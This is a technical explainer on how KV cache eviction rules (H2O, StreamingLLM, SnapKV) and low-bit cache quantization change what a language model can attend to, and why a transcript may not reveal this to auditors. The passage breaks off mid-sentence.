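# How KV cache eviction and quantization separate a language model's transcript from what it attends to

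## What the key-value cache holds and what a transcript records

A transformer-based large language model writes its answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it needs information about all the text so far, including the instructions, the user's messages, tool results and its own earlier words. When a token first passes through the model, the model computes a set of vectors for it, called keys and values, and the server stores them in the key-value cache, or KV cache. At later steps, the model uses these stored vectors instead of reprocessing the earlier text.

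The transcript, unlike the cache, is the full text of an exchange as a log or monitor receives it: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the messages, the tool results, and the model's written reasoning and outputs. Someone who audits a model or investigates an incident often has little else to work from, and may naturally assume that the model could attend to everything in the transcript when it answered.

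That assumption holds up well with an ordinary, complete cache. But the cache takes a lot of memory, and operators can shrink it by deleting the entries of some tokens (eviction) or by storing all the entries with fewer bits per number (quantization). Both methods change what the model can attend to while leaving the transcript the same.

### Attention, and why a model can cache it

Each token enters the model as a vector and passes through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention mixes in information from other tokens, and a second step transforms each token's vector on its own. The layer adds its results to the vector that came in. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

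Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, built attention out of units called heads. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the current token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far, itself included, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of components in a key, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of them all. The results are positive and add up to 1. These are the attention weights, and the head's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V:

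Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

(The √d is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, and very large scores push the softmax into a region where training signals all but vanish.)

If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is then about two thirds of the first token's value plus smaller fractions of the other two.

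A layer runs many attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, so what the model attends to has to be described separately for each head, layer and step.

A transformer can cache keys and values because a mask stops each token from attending to later ones. In the part of the transformer that generates text, Vaswani and colleagues set the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. Later text therefore cannot change an earlier token's vectors in any layer. A token's keys and values are final once computed, and every later step uses them, so storing them avoids repeated computation. The model can discard old queries because each step uses only the newest token's query.

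Above the first layer, a token's vector already contains information that attention brought in from earlier tokens, so the cache is more than a list of words in another format. For example, the entries for the full stop at the end of an instruction may contain some information about the instruction.

*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) divides generation into the usual two phases. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and stores their keys and values for every layer. During decoding, the model processes only the newest token at each step, appends its key and value to the cache, and computes attention for its query against everything in the cache.

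### How much memory it takes

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, makes a convenient example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers for the 8B design and a width of 4,096 split over 32 attention heads, hence 128 numbers per head. The 32 heads have 32 separate queries but share keys and values in groups of four, an economy that goes by the name of grouped-query attention, so each layer stores only 8 sets of keys and values ("KV heads"). *RefineKV* (2026) gives the same figures for version 3.1, with a context length of 128K tokens, and runs it in BF16, a format that takes 2 bytes per number. Hence, for each token:

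32 layers × 8 KV heads × 128 numbers × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB

At 131,072 bytes per token, the cache for a context of 131,072 tokens takes 16 GiB. (The two numbers are equal by coincidence.) The Llama 3 tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, so the text of that context is around half a million characters, or half a megabyte as a plain file. The cache is about thirty thousand times larger.

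The model's weights also take up about 16 gibibytes, at 2 bytes for each of 8 billion parameters. But all users share one copy of the weights, while each conversation needs its own cache, except for any opening text it shares with others. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, lists the memory of one Nvidia H100 accelerator as 80 GB, which leaves room for three full-length conversations after the weights are loaded. The memory shortage is worse for larger models. Singh calculates that a single 128,000-token sequence on Llama 3 70B needs 42 GB of cache.

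The cache also takes time to read. Each decoding step reads all of it, and at the H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, reading 16 GiB takes about 5 milliseconds per output token. Serving many users at once spreads the time spent reading the weights across them, but each user's cache still has to be read separately.

Newer designs change how much cache each token needs. Raschka, who has calculated cache sizes for a number of architectures, notes that the small Gemma 4 models reduce it by letting some layers reuse the keys and values of an earlier layer. He also lists Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, which needs more cache because it runs its 48 layers four times per token and by default caches all four passes. It uses 1.5 MiB per token, twelve times the figure for Llama 3.1 8B. But as long as a layer with full attention keeps the keys and values of every past token, its cache grows in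 proportion to the length of the conversation.

Singh writes the memory footprint as a product of factors. The architecture fixes one factor and the length of the context fixes another. An operator can store each number in fewer bytes, keep a smaller share of the entries, waste less space between entries, or let several requests share the entries of a common opening. The first two measures change what attention reads, while the last two leave the model's output unchanged. Operators have a strong incentive to use the first two because they also cut the memory traffic at each step.

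### When the log settles what the model could read

If nothing alters the cache, the text determines its contents, because a model with fixed weights computes each token's keys and values deterministically from that token and the ones before it.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, made this a formal requirement for a serving engine. Every cache entry in use or held for reuse must equal the value the model would compute from the same sequence of tokens with an empty cache. If this holds, the scores from which the engine picks the next token depend only on the model, its configuration and the tokens so far, no matter how the engine has batched, shared, discarded or rebuilt its caches. The researchers built an engine to this specification and used a program to check the proof that it complies. The proof assumes that some parts, such as the compiler and the graphics hardware, work correctly.

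Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, reach the same conclusion by examining the model's internals. Keys and values are projections of the residual stream, so the model could recompute everything the cache holds. They had six small models (135 million to 4 billion parameters) generate 30 tokens with a cache, then 30 tokens without one, reprocessing the whole sequence at every step. Each model produced the same tokens both ways.

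Thirty tokens is a short test, and cached and uncached runs can't be relied on to match exactly. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three models for up to 128 tokens in a 16-bit format and found that the cached and uncached runs always diverged at some point, because they add the same numbers in a different order and so round differently. In 32-bit arithmetic, the tokens no longer differed. Rounding differences can change a close choice between two words, but the model can still attend to the whole conversation.

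With fixed weights and a full cache, the transcript determines what the model could read, up to numerical noise. This holds only if the transcript contains every token that the server fed in. For example, OpenAI's guide to prompt caching mentions a hidden system message that OpenAI supplies, which a customer's own log would lack.

### Effective context

Here, the "effective context" of an attention head at a given step means the keys and values that the head can read at that step, with their positions and precision. (Papers on long-context benchmarks use the similar phrase "effective context length" for a measure of skill, the length up to which a model still performs well.) With a full cache, the effective context covers the whole transcript up to that step. It can differ from that full context in three ways.

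Entries can be missing because the operator evicts them or because a layer's design lets it see only a window of recent tokens. The three tokens in the earlier example had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first is deleted, the softmax divides by a smaller sum, and the other two weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27. The weights still add up to 1, so the calculation gives no sign that a token is missing.

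Deletion also makes the keys and values of later tokens differ from those in a full cache, because the model computes them without the deleted entries. From the first deletion on, the cache depends on what the server deleted and when, as well as on the transcript. The entries for tokens processed after the deleted token but before its deletion may still hold traces of it, so an evicted instruction may still influence the model even though the model can no longer attend to it directly.

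Qasim and colleagues give a rough idea of how quickly eviction changes a model's output. On two small models with a 512-token context, they compared five eviction methods with the full cache. Even with 75 percent of the entries kept, only 6 to 28 percent of the output tokens matched those produced with the full cache. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because once two continuations differ in a single word they tend to diverge further, and both can be good answers. Still, a rerun with a full cache may fail to reproduce what the model wrote with a compressed one.

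The operator can also store entries with few bits, which rounds them. Every token still has an entry, but the numbers in it are slightly wrong.

Cache entries can also sit at changed positions. Most current models encode a token's position by rotating its key through angles proportional to that position. They rotate queries the same way, so the attention score depends on the distance between the two. If software renumbers the tokens that survive a deletion, a key from a thousand tokens back can score as though it were much closer. Qasim and colleagues report that 29 of the 34 layers in Gemma 3 4B use a sliding window and count positions from the window's start. When they recomputed the model's keys and values without reproducing the window, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-option multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 49.2 to 25.0 percent, which is chance level. Their shortcut also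 removed the limit on how far back those layers could look, so the drop can't be attributed to positions alone.

### Token eviction and prompt-cache expiry

"Eviction" can also mean removing stored prompts from a prompt cache, which is unrelated to the eviction discussed here. In prompt caching, providers keep a prompt's keys and values for a while after answering it, in case the next request begins with the same text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a default lifetime of 5 minutes, which each use renews, and a one-hour option at a higher price. OpenAI lets customers choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours. Microsoft typically clears its in-memory caches after 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity, and has an extended option that moves keys and values to other storage and keeps them for up to 24 hours.

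People call this eviction too. In the blog post *Anthropic prompt cache has a 5-minute TTL by default*, Kawamura (2026) writes that an idle entry "is evicted" after five minutes. In technical papers, Singh uses the word both for methods that permanently drop individual tokens and for the routine clearing of old prefixes, and Qin and colleagues use it for cache pages that their engine discards and can rebuild exactly.

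Unlike prompt-cache expiry, token eviction changes the effective context. After a prompt-cache expiry, the server still has the text, because the client sends it again or the provider has kept it. If the server finds no stored prefix, it processes the full prompt from scratch, according to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101*. The customer pays more and waits longer, but the model can read the same text as before. After token eviction, the conversation continues without the deleted entries, and the server does not recompute them.

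For prompt caches, OpenAI's guide requires the entire prefix to match, so a change at one point rules out reuse of anything after it. This rule follows from the mask, because each token's entries depend on all the tokens before it, and editing one word near the top would make every later entry wrong.

The two can interact, at least in principle. If a server evicts tokens only while decoding, a user who replies within a minute continues with the reduced cache, but if the user returns after the cache has expired, the server rebuilds it in full from the text. The effective contexts would then differ, even though the transcripts up to that point could be identical.

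### Available to attention, or used by the model

With a full cache, an attention head can read any entry, but that entry may still have no effect on the answer.

The softmax gives every readable token some weight, but that weight can be tiny. If one token's scaled score is 8 points above another's, it gets about 3,000 times the weight. A token can therefore be available to every head in the model and contribute almost nothing in any of them. A large weight doesn't prove that the model uses the token either, because the value it multiplies may be small, and later layers may cancel what the head added.

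Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*. They tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as to answer in a particular language. Even with the full cache, Llama 3 followed some classes of instruction more reliably than others, so they divided each class's accuracy by its full-cache accuracy to compare how fast the classes declined under eviction. When an answer didn't comply with an instruction that was in the cache, the experiment can't show whether the model overlooked the instruction or took it in but failed to carry it out.

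If an auditor finds an instruction in the transcript and knows that the cache was kept in full, they can conclude that the model was able to read the instruction. If the answer violates the instruction, the model failed to follow it even though the text was available. If the auditor doesn't know the state of the cache, it is also possible that the model could no longer attend to the instruction.

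## How token eviction and sliding windows change what the model can attend to

A server that evicts tokens has to choose them before it is clear which ones the model will need, so it uses something it can already measure, such as how much attention each token has received, how recent the token is, or the size of its key. Different rules remove different parts of the same conversation, so the choice of rule matters to anyone who reads the transcript afterwards.

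### H2O and its heavy hitters

*H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known eviction rule, based on the observation that models spread their attention very unevenly. In almost every layer of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, more than 95 percent of the attention weights were under one percent of the largest weight in the same row. A few tokens, which the researchers called heavy hitters, received very large amounts of attention in total. Masking these tokens made the model's accuracy drop sharply, so the researchers designed a rule that keeps them.

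H2O (short for "heavy-hitter oracle") works as follows in each attention head:

1. The operator sets a budget, the largest number of entries the cache may hold. Until the cache is full, the server deletes nothing.
2. At each step, the newest token's query gives every cached token an attention weight. The server adds that weight to the token's running total.
3. When the cache goes over budget, the server sets the most recent tokens aside, since half of the budget belongs to them. Among the older tokens, it deletes the one with the lowest total.
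4. The freed memory goes to a new token, and no later step can read the deleted entry.

Recent tokens need this protection because they have had little time to accumulate attention. When Zhang and colleagues kept only heavy hitters or only recent tokens, performance fell by 2.85 to 22.75 percent.

A small example shows how an instruction can get lost. Take one head with a budget of four entries, two for heavy hitters and two for recent tokens, and the text "Please do not reply yet. Draft". If "do not" counts as a single token, that makes six tokens. The attention weights here are invented. When the head processes the full stop, it gives 0.50 of its attention to "Please", 0.05 to "do not", 0.15 to "reply", 0.10 to "yet" and 0.20 to the full stop itself. The running totals develop like this:

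| After processing | Please | do not | reply | yet | . | Draft | Server deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yet | 2.90 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.15 | | | nothing |
| . | 3.40 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.20 | | "do not" |
| Draft | 3.85 | | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 | "yet" |

At the full stop, the cache has five entries and the server must delete one. "Yet" and the full stop have the lowest totals, but the server keeps the two most recent tokens, so it deletes "do not". One step later it deletes "yet". The head can now attend to "Please", "reply", the full stop and "Draft".

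Suppose the model then has to decide whether to send the reply. Its query at that step might match the key of "do not" very well, but that entry has been evicted. Its attention total was low because the model had not needed it so far. The rule is generally weak in this way because it uses past attention to predict future need, and an instruction can go unused for a long time before it applies.

Kolawole and Smith (2026), in *EPIKV*, tested how well a token's total attention predicts its importance in written reasoning. They took correct solutions to competition mathematics problems, overwrote the reasoning 32 tokens at a time, and had the model produce the answer again. They counted a stretch as important if overwriting it changed the answer. The correlation between total attention and importance was 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.11, so they detected no relationship. Their preferred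 signal, which measures how sharply a token changes the model's internal state, reached 0.14, which also isn't clearly different from zero with so few solutions.

### Why a plain sliding window fails

A simpler rule keeps a fixed number of the most recent tokens, regardless of their attention totals. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian et al., 2023) tested this rule on Llama-2-13B with a book of 65,000 tokens. The test used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a model that guessed evenly among five tokens would score 5). With a window of the latest 1,024 tokens, perplexity was 5,158, so the model was no longer making sensible predictions. With the first four tokens of the book plus the latest 1,020, it was 5.40.

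The first four tokens of a book can't contain much that a reader needs thousands of words later. To test whether their content mattered at all, the researchers replaced them with four line breaks. The perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the original tokens.

This happens because the softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head has to put its attention somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant to the current one. Every later token can attend to the first tokens, and Xiao and colleagues argue that training therefore teaches heads to put their excess attention on these tokens, which they named attention sinks. "Please" is the attention sink in the toy example, and it receives several times as much total attention as any other token. In Llama-2-7B, the 4,096th token often gave more than half of its attention to the first token in all but the two lowest layers.

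If a sink holds 0.6 of a head's attention and the server deletes it, the softmax multiplies every other weight by 2.5. The head's output then contains far more of the other tokens' values than it did in training. This happens in most layers at once and does damage as soon as the first token leaves the window.

How many sinks a model needs depends on how its developers trained it. On Llama-2-7B with a cache of 4,096 entries, perplexity was 3,360 with no initial tokens kept, 11.88 with one, 10.51 with two and 9.59 with four. Keeping eight made little difference. Xiao and colleagues also trained a 160-million-parameter model with a dedicated sink token at the start of every training text, and it needed only that one.

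StreamingLLM keeps the KV cache entries of a few initial tokens, usually four, along with a sliding window of recent ones. Its perplexity held steady over texts of more than 4 million tokens.

### Fluent, but without the early text

StreamingLLM doesn't let the model read the early text. Xiao and colleagues say that the method doesn't extend the model's context window or improve its long-term memory, and that it is unsuitable for answering questions about long documents.

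They measured the limit by having the model read a stream of short lines and answer questions about earlier ones. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct, averaged over 100 samples of 100 questions each.

| Distance back to the answer | Cache of 2,048 entries | 4,096 entries | 8,192 entries | 16,384 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,840 tokens | 75.30 | 77.15 | 76.40 | 73.80 |
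| 2,300 tokens | 0.00 | 61.60 | 50.10 | 40.50 |
| 4,600 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 62.75 | 46.90 |
| 9,200 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 45.70 |
| 18,400 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Accuracy falls to zero once the answer is further back than the cache reaches. The table also shows that the model doesn't always make good use of text that is still in the cache. With the answer 2,300 tokens back, the model did worse with 16,384 cache entries than with 4,096, although both caches held the answer.

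In another experiment, the researchers joined the questions from a science test into one continuous stream, as if a user were asking them in turn. Llama-2-70B-Chat with a StreamingLLM cache of 1,024 entries answered 91.37 percent of the easier questions correctly, compared with 91.29 percent when it got each question separately. Each question could be answered without the earlier ones, so being unable to attend to them didn't lower the model's accuracy. But someone reading the log would see a long, competent conversation and couldn't tell that the model could no longer attend to most of it.

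Low perplexity is weak evidence for the same reason. Most words in a book are predictable from the sentences just before them, so a model can score well on average even with no access to the first chapter.

A chatbot that uses StreamingLLM can lose most of its system prompt, which is usually at the very start of the context. The cache keeps the first four tokens, which serve as attention sinks regardless of their content, and eventually drops the rest of the prompt. Losing the beginning also lowered scores in a test on long documents. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 11.6 on questions about stories when StreamingLLM kept 4 initial and 3,496 recent tokens. It scored 18.7 when the researchers instead cut the middle out of the text and kept 1,750 tokens at each end, and 18.2 when StreamingLLM also kept 1,750 initial tokens.

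### SnapKV, TOVA and key norms

SnapKV (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) deletes entries once, after the model reads the prompt and before it writes the answer. The researchers noticed that the tokens at the end of a prompt attend to much the same earlier positions as the answer later does. For each head, their method adds up the attention that the last few tokens (between 16 and 64 in their tests) give to each earlier position, then keeps the highest-scoring positions and all of those last tokens. It smooths the scores before choosing, so that neighbours of a high-scoring token tend to survive with it. Without this smoothing, the researchers explain, a model might find only the country code of a phone number and make up the rest.

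SnapKV is a form of question-aware compression when the question comes at the end of the prompt, as it often does, because it can then choose which positions to keep based on that question. The researchers also found that different questions about the same document made different positions important. So if the user later asks something else and the server is still using the same cache, the compression was question-blind for the new question, because the server chose which positions to keep before the user asked it.

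*Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* by Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) introduces TOVA, which at each step deletes the cached token that gets the least attention from the newest token's query. Unlike H2O, TOVA keeps no running totals of attention, so a token that was important for a thousand steps can be deleted after a single step in which it gets the least attention.

Key-norm scoring ranks tokens by the length of their keys. Devoto, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that shorter keys tend to receive more attention, so they keep the tokens with the shortest keys. Because this method uses no attention weights, it works with FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of attention that avoids storing the full table of weights. H2O needs those weights. When Kolawole and Smith made a model return them, a single prompt of 8,192 tokens used up an accelerator's 80 GB of memory, whereas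 FlashAttention could process 65,536 tokens. However, a token's key-norm score is fixed when the token enters the cache, and Kolawole and Smith point out that it can't respond to what the model needs later.

Bui, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Cache What Lasts*, instead try to learn a token's long-term value. They train a small add-on network that scores each token between 0 and 1 in every layer and head, and the score shrinks as the token ages. Their trained rule favoured initial tokens and problem statements over less meaningful punctuation, and in places it reproduced a sliding window by itself.

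### What the original papers claimed about quality

Zhang and colleagues claimed in 2023 that H2O could keep 20 percent of the cache with accuracy comparable to the full cache. On four multiple-choice tests with OPT-30B, H2O lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, while keeping only the most recent 20 percent of the cache lowered it by 18 to 37 points.

These tests made eviction fairly easy, however, because most of the text that the server could delete was helping very little. Each prompt contained five worked examples before the question. In a related comparison on PiQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, a model with a full cache scored 80.09 percent with five examples and 78.89 percent with none. H2O scored 79.22 percent.

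Li and colleagues tested much longer prompts in 2024, averaging about 13,000 tokens. They claimed negligible losses across 16 datasets when the cache kept 4,096 entries (about 32 percent) or 1,024 entries (about 8 percent). In a test where the model had to find one sentence in a long document, it retrieved the sentence correctly with 1,024 entries at lengths up to 140,000 tokens, and accuracy declined slightly beyond that.

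"Negligible" is a fair description of the loss on many of the question-answering datasets, but it understates the loss on summaries. With 1,024 cache entries, Mistral 7B's score for summarising government reports fell from 32.85 to 25.89. A summary draws on the whole document, while a question may need only one passage. Li and colleagues also ran H2O on these longer prompts with 4,096 entries, and it did much worse than its own paper might suggest. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, H2O lowered the score of Mixtral, a larger model, from 47.77 to 34.76. Li and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but the result fits the suspicion that the earlier tests were easy.

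A model can get the same average score with and without eviction but solve different problems. Kolawole and Smith ran a reasoning model on 495 competition problems, once with a full cache and once with a cache limited to 1,024 entries under RaaS, a rule that keeps the tokens the model has attended to most recently. Both runs scored 69.9 percent, but each solved 42 problems that the other didn't. In most of these 84 cases, the failed attempt repeated itself until it hit the length limit.

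An auditor can see loops like this in a transcript. With another eviction rule, the model found the correct answer to a problem, 2220, wrote "which is 2220" 279 times, and then repeated the digit 2 until it reached the length limit. But a loop doesn't prove that eviction occurred, because the same model also reached the limit on 89 of the 495 problems with its full cache.

### The effective context is not a shortened transcript

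An auditor who knew which words had been evicted could not learn what the model knew by reading the rest of the transcript. The toy example makes eviction look like crossing out words, since its remaining text reads "Please reply. Draft", but that picture is wrong for two reasons.

The tokens that survive eviction can differ between heads and layers. SnapKV picks the top positions separately for each head, and Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier method for ignoring how much a token's importance varies between heads and layers. Under a per-head rule, each of the 256 sets of keys and values in Llama 3.1 8B (8 in each of 32 layers) can lose different tokens. If every set kept a random 20 percent of tokens, practically every token would survive in at least one set. Real selections overlap much more than random ones, but a token missing from most heads may still be readable in a few, and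 whether those few are enough depends on what they do.

Implementations also differ in whether they select tokens separately for each head. To compare methods on equal terms, Kolawole and Smith applied a single selection to the whole cache, even for a rule designed to choose separately in each head, so their setup has one list of surviving tokens.

Even then, the surviving entries may hold traces of deleted tokens. In the toy example, the model could still attend to "do not" when it processed "reply", so above the first layer, the entry for "reply" may carry some information about the negation. The entry would not contain that information if the model processed "Please reply. Draft" as fresh text.

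How much information can survive this way depends partly on when the server deletes tokens. *MOMENTKV* (Li, Li and Lan, 2026) distinguishes eviction once after prefill from continuous eviction during decoding. SnapKV evicts once, after the model has processed the whole prompt, so every surviving entry could draw on all the text before it. When a server deletes tokens continuously, an entry can draw directly only on the tokens still present when the model computes it, though it may pick up older information indirectly through them.

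Models can learn to store text in this form. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) trained models to condense a prompt into the keys and values of a few special tokens, which then replaced the prompt. Bui and colleagues report that their learned eviction rule sometimes produced something similar to gist compression, though they hadn't designed it to. Neither result shows how much an ordinary model's entries preserve without being trained to do so.

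In the line-reading test from Xiao and colleagues, the answer was 2,300 tokens back and the window held the 2,044 most recent tokens, so the model had processed roughly 1,800 of the surviving tokens while it could still attend to the answer. Accuracy was 0.00 percent, so any traces of the answer in those tokens' cache entries were not enough to recover it. But the test asked for an exact detail from one line among many, which is probably the hardest thing to recover from a trace. A general instruction such as "answer in French" affects everything the model writes after it, so it might leave more of a trace.

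A direct measurement would compare two caches with the same surviving tokens at the same positions. The model would build the first by processing the full text before the server deleted entries, and the second by processing only the surviving tokens. Any difference in behaviour beyond numerical noise would come from traces of the deleted text in the first cache.

### Position numbers after a deletion

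After deleting tokens, the software must either leave the remaining ones at their original positions, with gaps where the deleted tokens were, or renumber them consecutively.

StreamingLLM numbers tokens by their place in the cache rather than in the original text, so evicting tokens leaves no gaps in the numbering. If the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 and the model is about to process token 9, the eight tokens get positions 0 to 7. To do this, the method stores keys before applying the rotation that encodes position, then rotates them at every step to match their current positions. Xiao and colleagues describe this renumbering as crucial because it lets the model keep working past the text length it was trained on.

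Renumbering the remaining entries can also make H2O fail. Kolawole and Smith ran H2O with a budget of 512 entries on 100 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The model solved 1 percent of them when the software renumbered the remaining entries and 61 percent when the entries kept their original positions. With renumbering, all 100 attempts reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. At 1,024 entries, 93 of the renumbered attempts ended without producing any tokens. The gap narrowed with larger budgets, and at 4,096 entries the model solved 67 percent with renumbering and 75 percent without it.

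The renumbered and original-position runs used different platforms, so the problem-by-problem results aren't paired. The platform is unlikely to explain the 60-point difference, because when Kolawole and Smith ran H2O with 1,024 entries on the same 100 problems under two sets of hardware and software, it scored 72 and 75 percent.

Renumbering helps StreamingLLM and badly degrades H2O, probably because the two methods keep different tokens. A StreamingLLM cache has a single gap, between the sinks and the window. Closing it changes the distance to the sinks, whose content hardly matters, but not the distances within the window. H2O's heavy hitters are scattered over the whole text. Closing the gaps between them changes nearly every distance, so the model attends to a step from early in its reasoning as if it had just written that step.

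This also means that an eviction rule's name and budget don't fully describe the effective context. Two servers could both run H2O with 512 entries and behave very differently, and the transcript wouldn't show which numbering each used.

### Layers with a built-in window

In some models, such as Gemma 3 4B, most layers have a sliding window by design. The server can delete those layers' entries that have left the window without changing the output, because the model would never read them again.

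When only some layers use a sliding window, the current token can't attend directly to a distant token in those layers, but it can in the remaining layers, which attend to the full context. Information can also travel through the window layers in stages. With a window of 1,000 tokens, an entry in one layer can include information from 1,000 tokens back, and an entry in the next layer can draw on that entry from another 1,000 tokens ahead. After three such layers, something 3,000 tokens back can affect the current token. StreamingLLM allows the same relay in principle, but it imposes the window on models that learned to attend to the full context directly, whereas models trained with windows have had the chance to learn what to pass on.

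The built-in window is also easier to audit. It is part of the model's published or at least fixed design, so an auditor can use the design and the transcript to determine which tokens each layer could read. For H2O, the auditor would also need the budget, the scores, when each token was deleted and how the software numbered the remaining tokens.

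## How low-bit quantization changes stored keys and values

Quantization keeps every token's entry but rounds the numbers in it. The rounding error depends on the number of bits and on which numbers share a scale.

### Rounding to a few levels

The simplest quantizer divides a range into evenly spaced levels. With B bits there are 2^B of them, so 4 levels at 2 bits, 16 at 4 bits and 256 at 8 bits. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *KIVI*, give the usual formulas for a block of numbers X:

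zero point: z = min X

scale: s = (max X − min X) / (2^B − 1)

stored code: Q(X) = round((X − z) / s)

number read back: X′ = s · Q(X) + z

The scale is the step between neighbouring levels, and rounding changes each number by at most half a step. One very large number in the block makes the step large for all the others.

In an attention head with four numbers per key, a token might have the key (0.2, −0.3, 0.1, 12.0). If the whole key shares one scale at 2 bits, the step is 4.1 and the levels are −0.3, 3.8, 7.9 and 12.0, so the three small numbers all become −0.3. If the small numbers have their own scale from −0.4 to 0.4, the step is about 0.27 and they become 0.13, −0.40 and 0.13. The first and third are now equal, but both still differ clearly from the second.

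Suppose the query is (2, −2, 1, 0). Its exact dot product with this key is 1.1, which gives a score of 0.55 after division by √4. With the single scale, the score is −0.15, and the token's weight relative to the other tokens is half what it should be. With the separate scale, the score is 0.60, and the relative weight is about 5 percent too high.

A block can be a whole tensor (for example, all the keys in a layer), one token's vector, or one channel, meaning the same component of the vector across many tokens. Most low-bit methods divide tokens or channels further into groups of, for example, 32 numbers. Smaller blocks make rounding more accurate, but each block needs its own scale and zero point. *FlagRot* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the total storage per number as b + m/g bits, where b is the size of the code, m is the number of bits used for each group's scale and zero point,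 and g is the group size. With 2-bit codes, groups of 32, and 16 bits each for the scale and zero point, the total is 3 bits per number. Storing the scale and zero point in 8 bits each reduces it to 2.5 bits, and the 16 GiB cache of a full-length Llama 3.1 8B conversation would then take 2.5 GiB.

### Outlier channels

The easiest choice is to give each new token its own scale and append the result to the cache. This works at 4 bits. On CoQA, a test of questions about short passages, Liu and colleagues measured 66.37 for Llama-2-13B with a 16-bit cache and 66.48 with a 4-bit one. At 2 bits, the result depended heavily on the direction of the blocks:

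| CoQA score at 2 bits | Values per token | Values per channel |
|---|---|---|
| Keys per token | 52.93 | 2.80 |
| Keys per channel | 63.53 | 2.88 |

To explain this, Liu and colleagues plotted the size of the cached numbers in Llama-2-13B and Falcon-7B. In the keys, the same few channels held very large numbers from token to token. When all the numbers in a token's key share one scale, the large ones ruin the precision of the rest, as the 12.0 does in the toy key. If each channel has its own scale, the large numbers share a scale only with one another. Quantizing keys per token produced almost five times as much error in the attention weights as quantizing them per channel.

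The values had no such pattern. Rounding them per channel gave a slightly smaller error in the values than rounding them per token (3.73 against 4.57 on the researchers' relative measure), but a much larger error in the attention output (49.89 against 3.55). Liu and colleagues attribute this to uneven attention, which makes the output consist mostly of the values of a few important tokens. When a scale covers one channel across many tokens, tokens that receive little attention can set the rounding step for the important ones. Per-token scales keep each token's error separate.

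*KVQuant* (2024) reports the same outlier channels in LLaMA-7B, but the rotation that encodes position moves an outlier's size back and forth between two paired channels of a key, so neither is consistently large. KVQuant therefore rounds keys before this rotation and applies the rotation after reading them back. At 3 bits, quantizing keys per channel and values per token improved perplexity on Wikipedia text by 3.82, and rounding before the rotation improved it by a further 0.82.

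KVQuant made two smaller gains by placing the levels unevenly, where calibration data showed that errors mattered most, and by storing the most extreme 1 percent of numbers separately at full precision. Together these measures brought the 3-bit cache to within 0.07 perplexity of the 16-bit one. The model was also especially sensitive to errors in the first token, which is usually the attention sink, so KVQuant can keep that token in 16 bits.

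Per-channel scales are awkward to use during generation because each scale covers a block of tokens, some of which may not exist yet. KIVI keeps the newest keys in full precision until it has enough to quantize a batch of complete groups, and it also keeps the most recent values in full precision. In Liu and colleagues' settings, this applies to up to 128 recent tokens. A model can therefore attend to an instruction's full-precision keys and values just after it arrives but only to rounded versions a few hundred tokens later, and the transcript doesn't show the change.

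KIVI also passes exact keys and values from layer to layer while it processes the prompt, and rounds only the copies it stores. The prompt's keys and values are therefore computed without rounding error. When the model generates later tokens, it attends to the rounded copies, so the new tokens' keys and values inherit some of the error.

### Why keys need more bits than values

An error e in a key changes that token's attention score by q·e/√d, where q is the query. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so an error of 0.7 in a score doubles or halves the token's weight relative to the others. The weights add up to 1, so a wrong score for one token also changes the weight of every other token.

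Unlike an error in a key, an error in a value doesn't change the attention weights. The error in the head's output is the weighted average of the value errors, so a token with a weight of 0.01 contributes only a hundredth of its error.

Keys also tend to have larger rounding errors. In *More for Keys, Less for Values*, Hariri, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured a mean squared error of 6.0 for the 2-bit keys of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.19 for its 2-bit values. Even at 4 bits, the keys' error was 0.24. With the same total memory, 4-bit keys and 2-bit values scored 75.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while 2-bit keys and 4-bit values scored 54.7 percent.

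Hariri and colleagues gave outliers no special treatment, which might have exaggerated the difference. But Xia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kitty*, found the same ordering with KIVI's per-channel keys:

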